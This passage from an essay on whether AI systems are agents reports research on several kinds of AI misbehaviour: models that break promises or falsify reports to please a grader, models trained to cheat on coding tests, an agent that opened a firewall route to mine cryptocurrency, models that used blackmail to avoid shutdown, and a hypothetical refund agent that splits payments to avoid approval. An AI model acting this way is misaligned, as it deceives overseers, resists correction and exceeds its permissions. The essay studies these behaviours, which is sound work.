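| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report. In one transcript from the promise test, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code. It then decided to make the promise and break it.

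### From a belief to a goal

These experiments bear on the problem of how to inform a system that its actions have new effects without simply rebuilding it. The late version of the model must already have had some tendency to act on information about the grader, because the documents described only what people and graders wanted, and similar documents changed the early version's behavior far less. This counts against the objection that the researchers built a new habit into the model, though further training does alter a network's weights.

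The three test models help to show whether a network's beliefs and aims can vary separately, as a person's can. On the short tasks, documents describing the same conflict led the model trained to please users and the one trained to please the grader to write code in different styles. Their beliefs about the conflict were presumably similar, so the difference came from what each had learned to aim for. This result is hard to explain if the models had only fixed habits, though it does not identify both a belief and an aim inside one network.

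The results don't show why the late version follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model respond to beliefs about the grader while a grader is present. The two kinds might act very differently if nobody were scoring them. The measure also doesn't show how much the model plans. A model following a general rule such as "work out what earns a high score, then do it" would produce a large gap whether or not it compares the results of several possible actions.

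The documents may also have changed more than one belief. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much material about honesty made the model more honest in general. Both sets discussed honesty, so this affects the absolute rates more than the gap between them.

### Shortcuts and incomplete models

Other trained systems turned out to have a much simpler internal structure than their behaviour suggested. In a well-known case that Højmark and colleagues cite, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. It appeared to pursue the coin as long as running right led there. Similarly, a model that cheats on its coding tests may have learned only to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, without any general goal of raising its score.

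One can use the belief test to look for the wider interest. Højmark and colleagues tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For one choice of coding style, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. In the same comparison, Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. So learning to cheat seems to make a model more sensitive to its grader, though the increase was much larger in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5.

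World models can also be less coherent than good performance suggests. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained many streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours, which a planner with an accurate map would have handled, the networks gave much worse directions.

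Nobody has yet produced a complete account of how a large model works, and the main research groups no longer focus on producing one. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is working better.

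Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's text is therefore becoming weaker evidence of whether it plans and for what, so researchers will depend more on reading its activations. Anthropic already monitors its models this way, but its interpretability team doesn't consider the readings reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

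## Which AI systems count as agents, and where are their boundaries?

We can find a plan in a network's activations without knowing where the system that has the plan begins and ends. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refunds. We could ask whether the model is an agent while it writes a single reply to a customer. We could ask the same about the model running in a loop, where a program lets it look up orders, issue refunds and keep notes. We could also draw a wider boundary that includes the training that produced the model, or one that includes several models that share the work, along with the managers who direct them.

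The table applies the main candidate requirements for agency to these four systems. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

| Requirement | One reply | Loop with tools and memory | Model with its training | Models with their managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers its surroundings | Only if someone acts on the text* | Yes, on many tasks | Yes, towards a better training score | Yes |
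| Feedback from its own effects | Only from its own words* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World model | Partial | Partial, plus its notes | Partial, in the trained model* | Yes, in the managers* |
| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | If the prompt mentions the change* | If it can find out* | Yes, after more training | Yes |
| Beliefs and aims cause its actions | Some evidence | Some evidence, with part of the aim stored outside the model* | Yes, if it includes the developers* | Yes, in the managers* |
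| Maintains itself | No | No | No* | Perhaps, if it includes the whole company* |
| History of learning or selection | Yes | Yes for the model, less so for the program* | Yes | Yes for the members, not always for the team* |

Whether the model gets feedback from its surroundings while writing a reply depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so writing a reply is a feedback loop if the text counts as part of the surroundings. If the text counts as part of the system, nothing comes back from outside until the customer answers.

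The team does well in the table mainly because it contains people, who meet every requirement by themselves. That doesn't make the team an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent, but this needs separate evidence. One could test the shop's team as Jørgensen and colleagues tested their simulated countries, by changing the costs of refunds and checking whether a single goal predicts how the whole team responds.

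### A fixed network that changes its plan

Kenton and colleagues concluded that a frozen policy generally fails their test because it won't change if its actions start having different effects. This fits a game-playing network that can't find out that the rules have changed, but it fits a language model less well. If the prompt includes a notice that the "refund" command now sends store credit and the "credit" command sends cash, the model can swap the commands without any change to its weights.

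Training can't plausibly have prepared the model for every such notice. If the shop's programmers shuffle what ten commands do and describe the new arrangement in the prompt, there are 3,628,800 possible arrangements. A model that ignored the notice would still choose the right command for one task in ten on average. If it gets all ten right for one random arrangement after another, it must be using the notice. That doesn't show that it is planning, since it could just look up each command in the notice.

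The system now issues different commands, which is what matters to the shop. A defender of the older verdict can still say that only the input has changed, as long as the prompt doesn't count as part of the policy. The same can be said of the mouse that repeats whichever choice last led to cheese. Unlike the single reply, the loop can also detect the change itself, from the fact that a customer who was owed cash received credit.

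### Learning from what actions lead to

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives a different reason for counting some frozen networks as agents. He starts from Dretske's view that, in an agent, learning must connect an internal state to a behaviour because of what the state indicates. He objects that this would count AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as an agent. Training gave AlexNet an internal pattern that indicates pandas and connected it to the label "panda", but AlexNet isn't pursuing a goal when it labels pictures.

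Butlin thinks an agent's learning must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it favours outputs because of what they make possible later. Q-learning does this. Suppose that in a video game, pulling a lever earns nothing but opens a door, and going through the door earns 10 points and ends the game. The program moves its estimate of each action's value towards

reward now + *γ* × best estimate in the next situation

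where *γ* makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9 and the program has learned that the door is worth 10, its estimate for the lever moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It comes to pull the lever because of where that leads. AlexNet couldn't learn anything similar, because its labels don't affect which picture it sees next.

For Butlin, an output is an action if this kind of learning helped to produce it, so a game-playing network is still an agent after engineers freeze its weights. A second network trained to copy the first one's moves would not be an agent, even if it played identically, because its training didn't depend on the moves' consequences. Butlin also excludes most bandit algorithms, since their choices don't change the situation they face next. A program that only chose left or right on Kenton and colleagues' icy squares could therefore be an agent by their test but not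 by his.

The verdict on the copied network is the hardest of these to accept, because copying could in principle produce exactly the same weights. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent when he first appeared.

On this view, two language models of the same design can differ in whether they are agents. In pre-training, a model predicts the next word of text that already exists, so its predictions don't affect what comes next. Butlin therefore denied in 2022 that models with only this training were agents. Reinforcement learning can reward a whole reply, so the model can learn to choose early words based on the words they lead to. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin wrote in 2024 that chatbots trained this way are agents, though with the reservation that they were trained on single prompts and not whole conversations. He considered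 models without this training borderline, because they may be able to learn from the text they are given as input. His clearest case was a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve.

### Acting for reasons, and degrees of agency

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons, because they represent and act on facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals.

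Dung (2025) replies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that this is only a sophisticated way of pursuing goals. In his view, a reason has to be a reason for the system itself. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether less demanding conditions would also suffice.

Dung's account of agency has five dimensions: acting for reasons, pursuing goals, acting without someone else's prompting, affecting the world without someone in between, and planning. He thinks a plain language model has a minimal goal, accurate text prediction, because attributing that goal helps people predict its behaviour. But the model runs only when prompted and can only produce text. Putting the same model in a loop changes how the system rates on these dimensions without changing the model's weights. The system can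 now issue a refund instead of recommending one, and if the system's boundary includes a timer that starts it every morning, it no longer needs a person to prompt it.

Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the refund loop has more agency than the single reply. The loop may be impossible to rank against a bacterium, which needs nobody to start it or keep it running but can't plan a week's work.

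Dung wants an account that allows for agents of any origin, whether evolved or designed. He also follows Butlin in requiring that a planner learn which actions lead to which results. These two aims are in tension, because a system could have the same knowledge built in by its designer and produce the same plans. Dung requires learning because it makes a system flexible, but one could test for flexibility directly.

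### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not autonomous agents under the definition that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. A language model doesn't produce or repair itself, its standards of success come from its developers, and it does nothing until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

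Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Tools and external memory can play the same role for a model. Its output then partly determines its later input, so it becomes more of a source of its own activity. But they think it still lacks a self to maintain and norms of its own. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have the structure of purposeful action without having any purpose.

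This verdict depends heavily on the argument that an agent's norms must come from maintaining itself, which many researchers reject. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that someone who thinks of the mind as processing representations can readily count language models as agents. The comparison with Leonard also weakens part of their case, because he is plainly an agent during the few minutes he can remember, so a lack of lasting memory can't be what disqualifies the model.

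### Where the control is

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides most tool-using systems into a learned core and an engineered runtime. The core is the model, which produces text. The runtime is the program around it, which turns some of that text into actions and decides which tools are available, what goes into memory, and when to retry or stop. The title refers to Descartes's division between mind and body, though the paper makes no claim about minds. A brain isn't divided into a core and a runtime, because the parts that make predictions are densely connected to those that store memories and control muscles.

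Some of what looks like the model's agency may therefore belong to the program that runs it. Suppose the shop's system spends three days trying to find a missing parcel. If the program puts "parcel still missing" into the prompt every morning, much of the persistence comes from the program. One can check by replacing only the program, then only the model, and seeing which change ends the search.

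Small changes to a prompt's wording or a tool's format can also change what the same model does, so a test of the model in one program may not predict its behavior in another. A model can seem less capable than it is until someone improves its tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its action, so even thoughtful written reflection wouldn't prove that a model meets Dung's condition.

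Developers can instead leave control of every action to people and use the model only for advice, although people may come to follow the advice without checking it. Or they can train the model to handle memory, stopping and recovery itself, which may make the system more robust but leaves fewer places where an outsider can inspect or block what it does. According to the paper, systems will probably move in this direction as developers train models on the results of long sequences of tool use. Control could then move from readable code into the model's weights without users seeing any change in the product.

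### Goals nobody specified

*Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a non-profit that develops alternatives to current AI designs, makes a similar division between goals. Explicit agency is the kind that engineers build in, for instance with a loop that keeps prompting a model to act until the task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. In one example, Alibaba researchers reported in December 2025 that an AI agent had opened a connection through Alibaba's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

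LawZero traces implicit agency to two stages of training. People express goals in what they write, so a model that learns to imitate human text also learns how people pursue goals, including bad ones. It might resist being shut down, for example, because people generally don't want to die. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for behaving like a coherent agent.

This is plausible, but such behaviour has other possible explanations. A model that resists shutdown might value its own survival, need to keep running to finish its task, or be writing what a character in that situation would do. One could test these explanations by telling the model that another system will finish the task just as well. If it stops resisting, survival was only a means to finishing the task. If it keeps resisting, one could present the same facts less dramatically to see whether the story was prompting the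 behaviour. Having a goal doesn't automatically bring a drive to survive. MacDermott and colleagues point out that navigation systems are somewhat goal-directed but show no such drive.

LawZero also cites an experiment in which several models, put in charge of a fictitious company's email, used blackmail when threatened with shutdown. It acknowledges that the set-up was contrived and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when the researchers told it to put ethical principles first. The instruction's success doesn't fit easily with LawZero's view that training hardwires such drives too deeply to suppress reliably.

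LawZero's proposal, Scientist AI, would train a model to judge whether statements are true. LawZero thinks this training would give the model no reason to seek goals. But anyone who put the model in a loop and had it rate statements such as "this action will complete the task" would add explicit agency back.

### Does imitating agents give a system their structure?

Every model trained on human text has agents among its causes, because people wrote the text to persuade, explain or complain. Garrabrant's conjecture that agent-like behaviour has agent-like architecture somewhere among its causes is therefore true of these models however they work inside, so we can't use it to determine whether they plan.

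The people who wrote the training text also had a much smaller role than the programmers of Block's conversation machine, who had thought of every reply in advance. None of the writers was thinking about this shop's refunds. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini use a similar difference to decide what can have a mind. They exclude anything whose every movement results from someone else's beliefs and desires about what it will do, such as a marionette. They think systems built on language models pass this test, while a company fails because its employees' beliefs explain what it does.

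Imitation could still give a model some of an agent's structure. To predict a strong chess player's moves in positions nobody has seen before, a model needs a way to find good moves, but it doesn't need winning as its own goal. If the text says that the player is a beginner, the best prediction may be a blunder. One model can also write both sides of a negotiation over a refund, arguing for the customer in one line and the shop in the next. In both cases, the model's skill is stored in its weights, but its aim comes from the prompt. The best candidate for the agent is then the model together with its prompt, for as long as the prompt keeps the aim fixed.

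Reinforcement learning can give the model an aim that persists across prompts, as the late version of o3 seemed to have when it sided with its grader. So a model that imitates may or may not have an agent's structure.

### Which part to change, and who answers for it

Suppose the shop's system pays out thousands of dollars to fraudsters. If other models also do this in the same program, the shop should first change the program, perhaps by requiring a manager to approve large refunds. If the model does it in several programs, its developers should look at its training, where raters may have given high scores to replies that pleased customers. If the managers told it to approve every claim within a minute, the fault may lie with their instruction.

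Identifying what caused an outcome doesn't settle who is answerable for it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the owner, who keeps a system running and can shut it down, from the principal, on whose behalf it acts. For example, a shop might be the principal of a refund system that a software company owns. The shop could withdraw the system's permission to issue refunds, and the company could shut the system down. Ferreira holds that the principal answers for what the system does under the principal's authority, and that the owner is responsible if there is no principal.

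In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle warn that calling a model an agent can help companies shift blame onto it. They think agency is a status that people give one another in social life, not a property that a model could have more or less of. One can reject that theory and still accept the warning, because even if researchers found the decision to pay the fraudsters inside the network, the model couldn't repay the money.

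People also use the word "agent" too differently for usage to settle much about which systems count. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a tension between its uses in AI research and in philosophy. Proposed minimum criteria differ too. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* excludes simple chatbots and treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on how they are built. Ferreira excludes any system that lacks perception, commitments, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraints or feedback. Chai and Railton prefer to profile a system on seven capacities, including planning and learning, and see little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a smart robot vacuum is a limited kind of agent.

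The shop needs to know how much the system can spend, how long it runs unattended, what it remembers and whether it changes its plans when told its actions will have different consequences. These facts don't depend on how "agent" is defined, so the shop doesn't need to choose between the definitions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) similarly proposes measuring and controlling agency separately from intelligence, so that a regulator could restrict how a system acts without making it less intelligent.

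The best reason to keep the word "agent" is that capacities such as memory and planning affect one another. Chai and Railton argue that these capacities form a connected kind because together they let a system pursue a goal over time. Suppose a shop's AI system can issue refunds of up to $100 without approval. If it can also remember earlier payments and plan ahead, it could avoid the approval requirement by splitting a $1,000 refund into ten $100 refunds. Testing its memory, planning and spending limit separately might not reveal this.
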